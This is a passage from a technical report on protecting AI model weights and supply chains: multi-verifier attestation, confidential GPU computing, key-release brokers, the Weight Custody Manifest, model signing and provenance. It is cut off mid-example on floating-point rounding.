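To appraise the whole machine, a single verifier would need reference values and policies for the processor, the guest system and every GPU. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this rarely works. A manufacturer may not want to reveal its reference values, or when it changes them. An organisation may keep its appraisal policy secret. Data centres also add new kinds of hardware, sometimes thousands of units at a time, and maintaining one verifier for all of them may cost too much. Their draft is further along in the IETF process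 than the Azure one, because a working group has adopted it.

The draft describes two basic patterns. In the first, a lead verifier receives all the evidence and sends each component's evidence to a verifier that specialises in that component. Each specialist returns a signed partial result, and the lead verifier combines the results.

Intel's Trust Authority already does roughly this. It checks the TDX evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's response and includes NVIDIA's claims in its own signed result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. In one of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes but the second has firmware and driver measurements that don't match, so the overall GPU result is false.

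If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. A delay can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before NVIDIA's response arrives. The weights stay safe, but a customer whose machine restarts during the outage can't restart the model. Intel can run a local copy of the GPU verifier to reduce this risk, although that copy still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

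In the second pattern, the verifiers work in sequence. The first appraises the components it can, then forwards all the evidence and its partial result to the next. The last verifier combines the partial results and sends the combined result back along the chain to the first, which returns it to the attester or the relying party.

| | Lead verifier | Verifiers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Required trust | The lead and the specialists fully trust each other, and the relying party depends on the lead | Neighbouring verifiers fully trust each other, and the relying party trusts them all |
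| Who checks that the evidence is fresh | The lead | The first verifier |
| What one compromised verifier can do | The lead can approve a bad machine or leak evidence, and a specialist can lie about its own component | Any verifier can drop evidence, delay the result or insert a false partial result |

For a publisher, the lead pattern is easier to manage because it has one main party to vet and one signature to check. It also reveals less, since each specialist needs to see only its own component's evidence. In a sequence, every verifier handles all the evidence unless the attester encrypts each piece for its intended recipient. However, a compromised lead verifier can invalidate all the other verifiers' checks. Deshpande and colleagues want the lead verifier to keep its keys in a secure environment and make its operation auditable, but an audit may find a false approval only after the publisher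 has released its key.

Who runs the lead verifier also matters. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that a relying party can check using only the chip maker's certificates from evidence that passes through a service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. If Microsoft ran the lead verifier for machines in its own cloud, the publisher would be trusting the platform operator to report honestly on its own platform. The Azure format allows the verifier to attach the original evidence, which the publisher could give to a second verifier for comparison, but this attachment is also optional.

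### All-or-nothing release

One assumption behind Kostal and colleagues' format is that release is all or nothing, so a single failed GPU blocks the secret for the whole virtual machine. Spina and colleagues apply the same rule to machines with several GPUs, as part of a wider scheme for combining verdicts.

The rule makes sense because the publisher loses control once the virtual machine has the key. Its software could send weights to any attached GPU, including the failed one, and the result cannot express a restriction such as "use GPU 0 only". The operator can get around a failure by starting a new virtual machine without the faulty GPU and requesting a new result.

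If every GPU must pass attestation, a machine with more GPUs is more likely to fail. If each GPU had an independent 1% chance of failing, a machine with eight would fail about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 0.077). Real failures often have a common cause, such as a faulty firmware rollout. In that case, fewer machines would fail than this calculation suggests, but several GPUs in the same machine would tend to fail together.

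"All" also refers only to the components in the result. If the virtual machine has three GPUs and the evidence covers only two, those two can pass while the third goes unchecked. The Azure format has no claim for the number of GPUs, whereas Spina and colleagues require the verifier to report the total and a verdict for each GPU. Without that number, the publisher depends on the measured software in the virtual machine to report every GPU it can use.

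### Hardware that stays the same after launch

The format also assumes that nobody changes the hardware after launch. Kostal and colleagues say the system must block changes such as adding a GPU to a running machine, but no claim in the attestation result shows that it does. The result is only a snapshot, so any change requires a complete new attestation. The operator owns the host, so a publisher that distrusts the operator needs guest software that refuses new devices.

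A short expiry time limits how long an outdated result can unlock further secrets. The sample result in the Azure draft is valid for eight hours, while Intel's is valid for five minutes. Expiry doesn't help with a secret the publisher has already released, because the virtual machine can keep it. If the key to the weights is the only secret, the publisher can refuse access only before releasing that key.

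### Models too large for one GPU

Kostal and colleagues' most restrictive assumption for AI is that each GPU keeps released secrets in its own isolated memory and doesn't share confidential data with other GPUs over NVLink or similar connections. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and it is much faster than going through the CPU.

A model that fits on one GPU can meet this condition. A larger model must be split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they generate. Those results come from the user's prompt and the weights, so they are also confidential. The GPUs could pass them through the virtual machine's encrypted memory instead, but this would be much slower. In practice, the assumption limits the format to models that fit on one GPU, although a machine can run several copies.

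This matches NVIDIA's older single-GPU mode, in which each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU and the two exchange encrypted data through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The sample in the Azure draft lists this mode as the purpose of its GPU report.

NVIDIA's newer systems go well beyond it, with different levels of protection for the links.

| System | GPUs in one protected system | Traffic between the GPUs |
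|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption on the H100 and H200 to improve performance. Attestation for Protected PCIe mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. An answer in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise data on these links, but adds that the equipment to read NVLink traffic may be hard to obtain. A publisher might accept this risk in a guarded cloud data centre, but it would be harder to accept in the hospital's machine room, where the customer has unsupervised access to the hardware.

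The B200 and B300 have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Support took some time to arrive. One user in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Later posts describe working eight-GPU B200 systems with a newer driver.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a model of this size, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, on B300 GPUs with Intel TDX. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 397 GB, which is too much for a single B300. With confidential computing on, each GPU produced 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, depending on prompt length and how many requests ran at once. These are the vendor's own measurements of one model, but they suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason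 to run large models without confidential computing.

The Azure format therefore lags behind the hardware. To cover a model split across GPUs, it would need claims showing whether the links between the GPUs are encrypted, and an entry for each switch that connects them, if there are any. A publisher that accepted the current format for such a model would have to check the links by other means.

The all-or-nothing rule would also need to be reconsidered for the Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms. If each GPU independently failed 1% of the time, as before, at least one of the 72 would fail about half the time.

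## NVIDIA's design and the Weight Custody Manifest: publishers releasing weights

A publisher can learn from a verdict like the one in the Azure format whether a machine is acceptable, but also needs a service that keeps the decryption key, applies a release policy and delivers the key to machines that pass. NVIDIA describes such a service in its reference design, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, which has one version for virtual machines and another for Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across a group of servers.

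NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design explains that publishers of proprietary models mostly protect their weights by keeping them in the cloud and selling access over the internet. Many of their customers would rather process sensitive data on machines they control, and some also want to avoid paying for each request. A few companies already use confidential computing to protect their weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA names Deepgram, which does this for its voice models, and SpaceXAI, which does it for its own models on Dell servers.

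### From the signed image to the first request

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A pod is a group of containers that run together. Pods normally share their server's operating system, but the open-source project Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, which can be confidential.

The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has twelve steps.

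1. The publisher builds and signs the workload image, which contains the program that will run the model.
2. The publisher encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
3. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register reference values for the guest system, the runtime policy, the workload image, the GPU's state and the target environment. The runtime policy is a set of rules about what the host may ask the virtual machine to do.
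4. The operator prepares the servers, including their firmware, their confidential GPUs and the setting that makes Kubernetes start a pod in a confidential virtual machine.
5. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable server.
6. Kata starts the pod inside a measured confidential virtual machine.
7. A program in the virtual machine, the Confidential Data Hub, asks the key broker for the model's key.
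8. Another program there, the Attestation Agent, gets a fresh nonce and collects evidence about the processor, GPU, guest system, workload, runtime policy and identity.
9. The key broker has an attestation service check the evidence.
10. If the evidence passes, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
11. The workload decrypts the weights in protected memory.
12. The model starts accepting approved requests over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use.

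According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the image in step 1 contains the inference server (the program that runs the model), startup code, certificate handling and health checks. The publisher leaves out packages it doesn't need and disables interactive administration, so administrators can't routinely log in. Emergency access needs separate approval. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on encrypted storage or downloaded after startup. Whoever stores or transfers them can't read them, so the publisher doesn't have to trust the hospital's disks or network.

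In the virtual-machine version, the publisher supplies the whole guest image, including its operating system, and the operator launches it without Kubernetes. The order of events is otherwise much the same.

### The key broker and its policy

Three services decide whether a machine gets the key. The key broker receives the request and either stores the key or can have it unlocked, often with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for keys. The attestation service, the verifier, compares the evidence with entries in the third service, the store of reference values. Because the services are separate, someone can register the hash of a new firmware version without handling any keys.

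NVIDIA lists seven reasons for refusal. Most of them can result from an attack or from ordinary maintenance.

| Reason for refusal | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stale evidence | Someone replays an old report | The answer arrived after the nonce expired |
| Unexpected firmware | Someone altered the firmware | The operator updated it before anyone registered the new hash |
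| Unexpected guest measurements | Someone modified the guest system | The publisher shipped a new image without registering it |
| Unexpected runtime policy | The operator loosened the rules to get a command line | Someone edited a configuration file |
| Disabled security features | The host wants to read memory through debug mode | A technician left a test setting on |
| Revoked collateral, such as a chip's certificate | Someone uses a key that the manufacturer no longer trusts | The operator missed a security update |
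| Unapproved GPU state | The operator turned off the GPU's confidential mode | The GPU restarted in its ordinary mode |

These checks work only if the list of reference values is correct. In its own machine room, the hospital is the operator, one of the parties that register these values in step 3. If it could add the hash of a tampered image, that image would pass every later check and receive the key. NVIDIA makes a "key-release authority" responsible for the reference values and the release policy but leaves open which company takes that role. For the publisher, the choice of that company is probably the most important decision in the deployment.

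In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the publisher loads its keys and policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. The hospital could then restart the model without an internet connection, provided that the verifier and its certificates were also available locally. However, the key would be in the same building as the people the publisher wants to protect it from. If it were stored on an ordinary server, an administrator could copy it and skip attestation.

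One solution is an HSM that only the publisher can administer. Another is to run the broker inside a TEE. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a broker that runs in its own confidential virtual machine. A publisher could check that machine's attestation before giving the broker a key.

Confidential AI, which develops its own variant of Kubernetes, also had a problem with what the evidence identifies. Its system usually puts a whole Kubernetes server, with all its pods, in one confidential virtual machine. The attestation report covers the software present at launch, but the containers start later, so two pods with different programs produce the same report. If the broker checked nothing else, one pod could fetch the other's secrets. Kata avoids the shared report by giving each pod its own virtual machine, but the evidence still has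 to identify the workload.

Confidential AI solves this by binding the workload's identity to the report. The identity includes the program's startup options, so a pod that runs the right image with the wrong options gets no key. A publisher should insist on this check in any system, because in many server programs a single option can turn on logging of every request or open a debugging port.

### What each party controls

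NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among seven parties. This is the division for virtual machines, with the parties' names adapted to the terms used so far.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | Weights, guest image and release policy | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
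| Customer | Rules for data, users and retention | Deciding which data may enter the service and what it may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | Physical servers, firmware, networks, storage and monitoring | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of confidential-computing software | Startup code for the guest image, attestation and measurement tools | Correct isolation, verifiable measurements and patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
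| Application developer | User interface, prompt handling and access rights | Following the customer's data policy | Model keys or unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, policies and the key store | Enforcing the policy and auditing releases | Administrative access to the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Sending permitted inputs to approved applications | Model internals or administrative control |

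One organisation can hold several of these roles, but some combinations cause problems. If the hospital's IT department also became the key-release authority, the same administrator could approve a doctored image, launch it and collect the key. If the publisher became the authority, the hospital would need the publisher's cooperation every time the server restarted. An outside company could act for both, but they would then have to trust one more party.

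In the Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the software supplier provides the guest system and the publisher provides only the workload that runs in it, so the protected area contains code from two companies. NVIDIA therefore adds that the supplier must not see the customer's data.

The operator can still switch off the server, block its network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. Encryption can't prevent this, so in both versions NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the machine available.

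### A refusal at the hospital

Suppose the publisher licenses its record-summarising model to the hospital, and an outside company acts as the key-release authority. The policy allows the broker to release key 17 only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The evidence contains the nonce that the verifier issued for this request.
2. The certificates for the processor and GPU lead back to their manufacturers, which have not revoked them.
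3. The guest image and its startup options match a version that the publisher approved.
4. Debug mode is off, Secure Boot is on and the GPU is in confidential mode.
5. The GPU's firmware is version 9 or later.
6. The evidence shows that the processor and GPU belong to the same machine.
7. The machine is one of the two that the hospital has licensed.

A GPU fails, and a technician replaces it with a spare that has been in storage for a year. The spare is genuine and in confidential mode, but it runs version 8 of the firmware, which has a flaw that lets the host read GPU memory. The virtual machine starts normally and requests the key. Condition 5 fails, so the broker withholds the key. The weights stay encrypted, and the model never starts accepting requests.

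NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies what the components should report in such a case. For the hospital, the messages could look like this.

| Recipient | Message |
|---|---|
| Startup program in the virtual machine | Denial of key 17, with a request number and the policy version |
| Hospital's server team | GPU 0 failed attestation because its firmware doesn't match the reference value |
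| Hospital's security team | Type of error, affected component, request number and policy version |
| Key-release authority | Audit record of the denial |
| Doctors and nurses | The summarising service is unavailable |

NVIDIA excludes prompts, responses, keys and model data from these logs. It doesn't list the publisher among their recipients, so the publisher should arrange for the key-release authority to notify it of refused requests. A series of refused requests from one server could mean that someone is testing which changes the policy allows.

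The broker also distinguishes a denial from a "dependency error", which means it couldn't reach another service it needs. This saves the server team from replacing a healthy GPU because a certificate service was down.

The server team fixes the problem by updating the card's firmware and restarting the virtual machine, which then makes a new request with a new nonce. The hospital might prefer to ask the publisher to accept version 8 for a week, but other licensed servers with the same flaw could then also get the key unless the exception named this one card.

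### Code that the hospital cannot inspect

The evidence in this example mainly protects the publisher. The hospital learns only that the server is running the program the publisher chose. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design doesn't stop the publisher from supplying a malicious guest image. The design also doesn't protect against vulnerable code in the image or an application that logs the data it receives.

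The publisher supplies the inference server, which reads every patient's record unencrypted. A malicious version could save the records and send them out with a routine status message. It would pass attestation, because its hash would be on the publisher's own list. A mistake seems more likely than malice. For instance, a developer could turn on detailed logging to find a bug, then ship an image that stores every prompt.

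Confidential computing also makes this kind of problem harder for the hospital to notice. On an ordinary server, an administrator can attach a debugger, read the program's memory or look through its files. NVIDIA's design blocks this access because anyone who could use it to look for stolen records could also copy the weights.

NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules. It doesn't think they usually need unrestricted access to each other's source code. Where the code handles sensitive data, NVIDIA suggests they may also need a source review, a third-party audit, a software bill of materials (a list of the components in the image) or evidence of a reproducible build. A hospital would be a clear case for these stronger measures.

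A source review can find a logging function, although a skilled programmer can disguise one as a bug. Few hospitals have staff who can do this review, and the publisher may not want customers to read code that reveals how its model works. A third-party auditor avoids both problems. The publisher shows its code only to the auditor, who signs the hash of the approved version. But each audit covers only one version. If the publisher issued an update every two weeks, the auditor would have to check 26 versions a year, and the hospital would have to choose between running unaudited code and postponing security fixes.

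The auditor reads source code, but attestation identifies the compiled program. The reproducible build that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend lets the auditor check that the program was compiled from that code. Without it, the publisher could show the auditor clean code and ship something else. A bill of materials is much weaker evidence, because it helps the hospital find libraries with known vulnerabilities but wouldn't expose a logging function that the publisher wrote itself.

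An audit also helps only if the hospital knows which version is running. In NVIDIA's twelve steps, the evidence goes to the key broker, and the customer doesn't check it before sending data. The hospital should therefore ask for its own copy of the attestation result and withhold patient records from any version its auditor hasn't approved.

Network limits depend least on the publisher's honesty, because the hospital enforces them outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's design gives the model a single narrow HTTPS endpoint for approved callers, closes the administrative ports and lets the customer control outgoing connections. If the hospital's firewall blocks every outgoing connection, a malicious program can collect records but can't send them to the publisher. The program could still reveal one patient's details in an answer about another, so the hospital also has to control who can query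 the model.

The key broker complicates this defence. If the broker is outside the hospital, the virtual machine needs a connection to it, and the hospital can't read the encrypted traffic. A malicious image could hide pieces of patient records in its requests for a key. Moving the broker into the hospital removes that connection but brings back the publisher's worry about its key. Running the broker in a TEE in the hospital could reduce both risks, if both parties can examine the broker's code.

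For most hospitals, strict network limits and an independent audit would probably give more protection per pound than their own source review. The network limits also keep working when the auditor misses something.

### The publisher's conditions in a signed file

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, proposed a standard format for release policies, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). According to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the company released it as a developer preview with a Python software kit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

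Siddique explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). A manifest is a file that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may decrypt them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must provide. Both the builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, sign the manifest. It can also link to a separate signature on the model file that shows where the weights came from.

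These signatures address the weakness in step 3 of NVIDIA's flow. If the operator registers some of the reference values, the publisher has to trust that nobody has added a doctored image to the list. With WCM, the publisher signs the list, so any later addition would invalidate the signature.

Valid signatures don't prove that a manifest is genuine. A hospital administrator could write a new manifest for the same weights, approve a doctored image in it and sign it with two keys created for the purpose, and both signatures would be valid. The broker therefore has to "pin" the genuine manifest by storing its identity in advance and rejecting any other. Whoever controls this setting controls the release, so the publisher still has to choose its custodian carefully.

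The exchange uses a temporary key pair to deliver the model's key, as the Azure format does. The software that will run the model asks the broker for a single-use challenge. It then sends evidence tied to that challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. This includes the GPU's evidence if the manifest requires it. The broker makes the usual checks and looks for the measurement on the manifest's list. If everything passes, it "seals" the model's key by encrypting it with the temporary public key. An attacker who relays an approved server's evidence gets a sealed key that only that server can open, and a substituted public key wouldn't match the signed evidence.

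Siddique warns that if an approved program can export weights, it can still do so after attestation. The publisher therefore has to check whether a customer could make the serving software write the weights to a disk or a network connection.

### What OPAQUE has tested

In the public demonstration, a program creates a manifest, signs it with a builder's key and a custodian's key, and pins it at the broker. It then requests a key from the broker twice. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, reporting that the changed measurement was not in the accepted list.

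The demonstration tests only the decision rule. Pogorelec points out that the broker and the workload run in the same ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration doesn't use a TEE, load any weights or seal the key.

The test suite is broader, with 91 checks on four levels (32 on the first, 37 on the second, 12 on the third and 10 on the fourth). The checks cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of derived models, such as versions a customer has trained further on its own data. OPAQUE's reference software passed all 91, but OPAQUE also wrote the tests, and Siddique calls the result a self-test and not an independent certification.

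| Test | What ran | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | One approved and one changed measurement, with synthetic evidence | Whether the release works with real hardware and a sealed key |
| Test suite | 91 checks of the protocol's logic, with synthetic certificates | Whether the software verifies a real GPU's signatures, which the suite skips |
| OPAQUE's hardware runs | The key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud | Whether outsiders can reproduce the result |
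| Two independent builds of the software kit | Identical output across 5,948 files | Whether the code itself is correct |

The hardware runs are the only evidence that the exchange works outside a simulation, and only OPAQUE has vouched for them. A publisher could check this claim with fairly little effort by repeating the exchange on the model of server it plans to use. The test should include some requests that ought to fail, such as one from a GPU with its confidential mode off. The identical builds let a custodian or customer confirm that the software kit it received matches the published source code.

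The WCM specification also hasn't reached version 1.0, and Siddique argues that an open format needs independent implementations. A second team that wrote a broker from the specification alone would probably find ambiguities that OPAQUE's own tests can't reveal, because OPAQUE interpreted the rules on both sides.

### Withdrawing access after release

WCM also lets a publisher withdraw access. The software that runs the model has to renew its authorisation on a schedule. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

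The publisher can't delete anything on the hospital's server remotely, so withdrawal relies on software that the publisher approved and the attestation confirmed was running there. That software deletes the key if a renewal is refused or missed, so the hospital can't keep the key by disconnecting the server from the network.

The length of each authorisation determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. If the server renews halfway through a 24-hour authorisation, it can run for up to a day after a withdrawal, but the model keeps running through any broker outage shorter than 12 hours. With a one-hour authorisation renewed at the same point, the publisher waits an hour at most, but a 30-minute outage can shut the model down. The hospital therefore depends on the custodian as well as its own staff to keep the model available, and it should negotiate the schedule before doctors come to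 rely on the model.

Frequent renewals also give a malicious image more chances to leak data. If the image could hide one kilobyte in each renewal and a patient summary took up two kilobytes, it could leak about 365 summaries a year by renewing every 12 hours, or about 8,760 by renewing every 30 minutes. A broker on the hospital's premises would avoid the problem, as long as it didn't pass the hidden data on.

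Siddique notes that the deployment needs a suitable clock. In many virtual machines, the host supplies the time, so a hospital that wanted to keep a withdrawn model could set the host's clock back each day and the authorisation would never seem to expire. The software therefore needs a source of time that the host can't rewind. Pausing the virtual machine would also stop its timer, but a paused model can't answer requests, and the software could check a signed time from outside before it resumed answering them.

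Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been wiped from memory. A program can mark a key as deleted while its bytes remain in memory until something overwrites them, and there may be other copies. Once the decrypted weights are in GPU memory, the model can keep running without the key, so the software also has to stop the model and clear the weights.

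Shutting down the virtual machine removes both more reliably. In NVIDIA's design, readable weights exist only in protected memory, unless the policy allows encrypted storage inside the guest. The system also cleans up temporary files at shutdown. Every restart then requires a new key release, which the publisher could refuse even without scheduled renewals, although a server may run for months before restarting.

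| Situation when the publisher withdraws access | Effect |
|---|---|
| The server has encrypted weights but no key | The broker refuses the key, and the weights stay unreadable |
| Approved software is running the model | The model stops when its authorisation runs out, if the clock and the wiping work |
| Someone has copied the key | The copy still decrypts every file that the publisher encrypted with that key |
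| Someone has copied the decrypted weights | None |

If someone has copied the key, the publisher can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but the copied key will still decrypt any old files that people have kept. If each customer had a different key, a key stolen from one hospital wouldn't open the files sent to another. A thief could still get the model by decrypting that hospital's file, because every customer's file contains the same weights.

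The broker may also have no reason to withdraw access. Pogorelec notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. An attacker with that key could forge evidence, obtain the model's key and keep renewing on time, while appearing in the publisher's records as a normal customer.

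## Signed, traced and tested models: evidence for integrators

Many publishers let anyone download their models' weights. Suppose the hospital hires a contractor, the integrator, to build its record-summarising system around one of these open models. To decide whether to build on files from someone else's server, the integrator needs to know who published them, how the publisher made them, and how the model performed in a test. Each question needs its own evidence, because a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

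### Who published the files

A signer uses a private key to compute a signature over a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But a model is a folder of files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. Signing only the weights would leave the other files open to tampering. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the output of fifteen deployed language and vision models by changing only the code and settings around them.

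*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that covers a model's whole folder. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

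According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. To check one, the contractor downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source program. Suppose that program finds the following (with made-up, shortened hashes):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
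|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | 90ab | 90ab |
| Tokenizer | 3f52 | d806 |

Someone has edited one entry in the tokenizer, so "micrograms" gets the same number as "milligrams". The model now receives the same input for both units, so a summary could turn a dose of 50 micrograms into 50 milligrams. The weights are unchanged, but verification fails because the tokenizer's hash doesn't match.

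Writing d806 into the manifest would invalidate NVIDIA's signature. But the attacker could sign a new manifest with their own key, as with the Weight Custody Manifest, so the contractor's program has to require NVIDIA's certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore has users decide whose identity they trust before checking the signature.

Under NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same online service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The contractor should get the certificate once by a separate route and keep it for later downloads.

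The signer also may not be the company that trained the model. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA adds its signature just before publication. The badge shows the contractor that NVIDIA released these files, but the contractor has to trust NVIDIA that they came from Meta.

The format leaves the choice of key to the signer.

| Signing method | What the contractor has to trust | Main drawback |
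|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The public key | Nothing in the key identifies its owner |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | The signer vouches for its own identity |
| Certificate from an organisation's own authority | The authority's root certificate | The signer has to protect a long-lived key |
| "Keyless" signing with Sigstore | The signer's account, the login service behind it, and Sigstore | Checking requires Sigstore's servers |

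Sigstore is a set of open-source signing tools and services. In keyless signing, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that account. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log. The signer has no long-term key to lose, but anyone who takes over the account can sign in its name, though the real owner can spot the false signing in the log. For a hospital server with no internet connection, a conventional key or certificate is more practical.

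### Signing without checking

More publishers have started signing models than users have started checking the signatures. Besides NVIDIA, IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, although IBM's *Signature verification* labels the feature experimental and warns that changes could break it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model when its author uploads it to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

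Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking signatures when a model is deployed is still manual work. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, widely used software for running models on Kubernetes. By default, KServe downloads the weights every time a model starts and doesn't compare them with anything. Red Hat ships a tool that adds a signature check to pods an administrator selects, but it only checks files already on the disk and isn't involved in the download.

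Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download program. Hashing barely slows the download if the program does it as the data arrives. A plain download of 140 GB took 2,220 seconds, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Reading the files again afterwards to hash them brought the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more.

The program also has to refuse a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace the weights can delete the signature too. Old versions are harder to deal with because their signatures are still valid. If a publisher fixes a dangerous flaw in version 3, an attacker who controls the storage can put version 2 back. A different model from the same publisher would also pass. The contractor's policy should therefore name the signer and either the model and version or, better still, the exact hash.

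### How the publisher made the files

A signature protects the files as they were when the publisher signed them. Google (2025) states that signing lets users trust a model if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder changed the weights on the training server before the publisher signed them, the signature would protect the changed version.

A build provenance record for this earlier stage typically lists the hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and names the service that ran the job. Ideally that service signs the record, so the developer who started the job can't edit it. The SLSA guidelines explain how to do this for ordinary software, and tools from the Sigstore project can generate such records for models built with GitHub Actions or on Google Cloud.

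A compromised build service could sign a false record, which is why Microsoft wants evidence from the build system too. For the contractor, following that rule would look like this:

1. The signed build record connects the hash of the weights to a training job.
2. An attestation report from the training machine shows which software it was running, and includes the key that signed the build record.
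3. The training software came from another build machine, so the contractor asks for that machine's record and report too.
4. The contractor continues until it reaches hardware that it accepts.

Step 3 grows quickly because a training system contains drivers, libraries and compilers that many organisations built on their own machines. The contractor would soon reach components with no such evidence, and would have to either trust them or rebuild them and compare the results with the originals.

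Microsoft wants later updates to go through an approved build environment too. Then, if a technician at the hospital edits a prompt template on the server, the change shows up as a mismatch with the approved measurement instead of becoming the new standard unnoticed.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes AICert, an early attempt to produce this kind of evidence for a model. AICert trains a base model further and uses the training machine's TPM to tie the new weights to the code and data that produced them.

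| TPM registers | What they record | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Boot registers | Everything from the firmware to the training server's software | AICert's verification program |
| Register 14 | The base model and the other training inputs | The user, by hand |
| Register 8 | The finished weights | The user, by hand |

The TPM signs all the registers together, so one report links the inputs to the result. AICert's program contains the right values for its own fixed software image, but it doesn't contain the values for the data a particular user expects, so the user has to check those manually. A user who skips this check learns only that an AICert machine trained some model on some data.

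Mithril Security calls the resulting proof of provenance "irrefutable", which is too strong. A TPM records hashes but doesn't isolate the training program. An intruder who got in after startup could swap the weights just before AICert hashed them, and every register would still look right. Running the job inside a TEE would make this much harder. The contractor also has to trust the cloud provider, which vouches for the TPM's key. Finally, AICert's evidence starts from a finished base model and can't show how that model was trained.

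### Large models and their quantised copies

For large models, a chain reaching back to the training data still appears to be only a proposal. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) outlines a series of signed records that runs from the training documents through the weights to each answer. Every record includes the hash of the one before it. The first record covers a hash of every document in the training set, so a publisher could later prove that it had used a particular document without revealing the rest.

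Sharif submitted the design to the IETF as an individual, and its first version expired in October 2026. Some of its fields would contain only unverified claims by the publisher, for example that all the data is licensed or that a screening found no poisoned documents. Signing these claims makes the publisher accountable for them, but the contractor still can't tell whether they are true.

Even much simpler steps lack usable records. To fit a model on a smaller machine, many people run a quantised copy, in which each weight takes up about 4 bits instead of 16. Usually someone other than the publisher makes the copy, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The maker can sign the copy, but that only shows who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, the contractor would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

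Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked how often a model repository records enough information to repeat the model's conversion. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and excluded two that had no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed. Of these, 148 lacked only the software version and build settings, which GGUF has no standard field for.

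These settings matter because of rounding. A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding once at the end. Take 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.0055, rounded to three digits:

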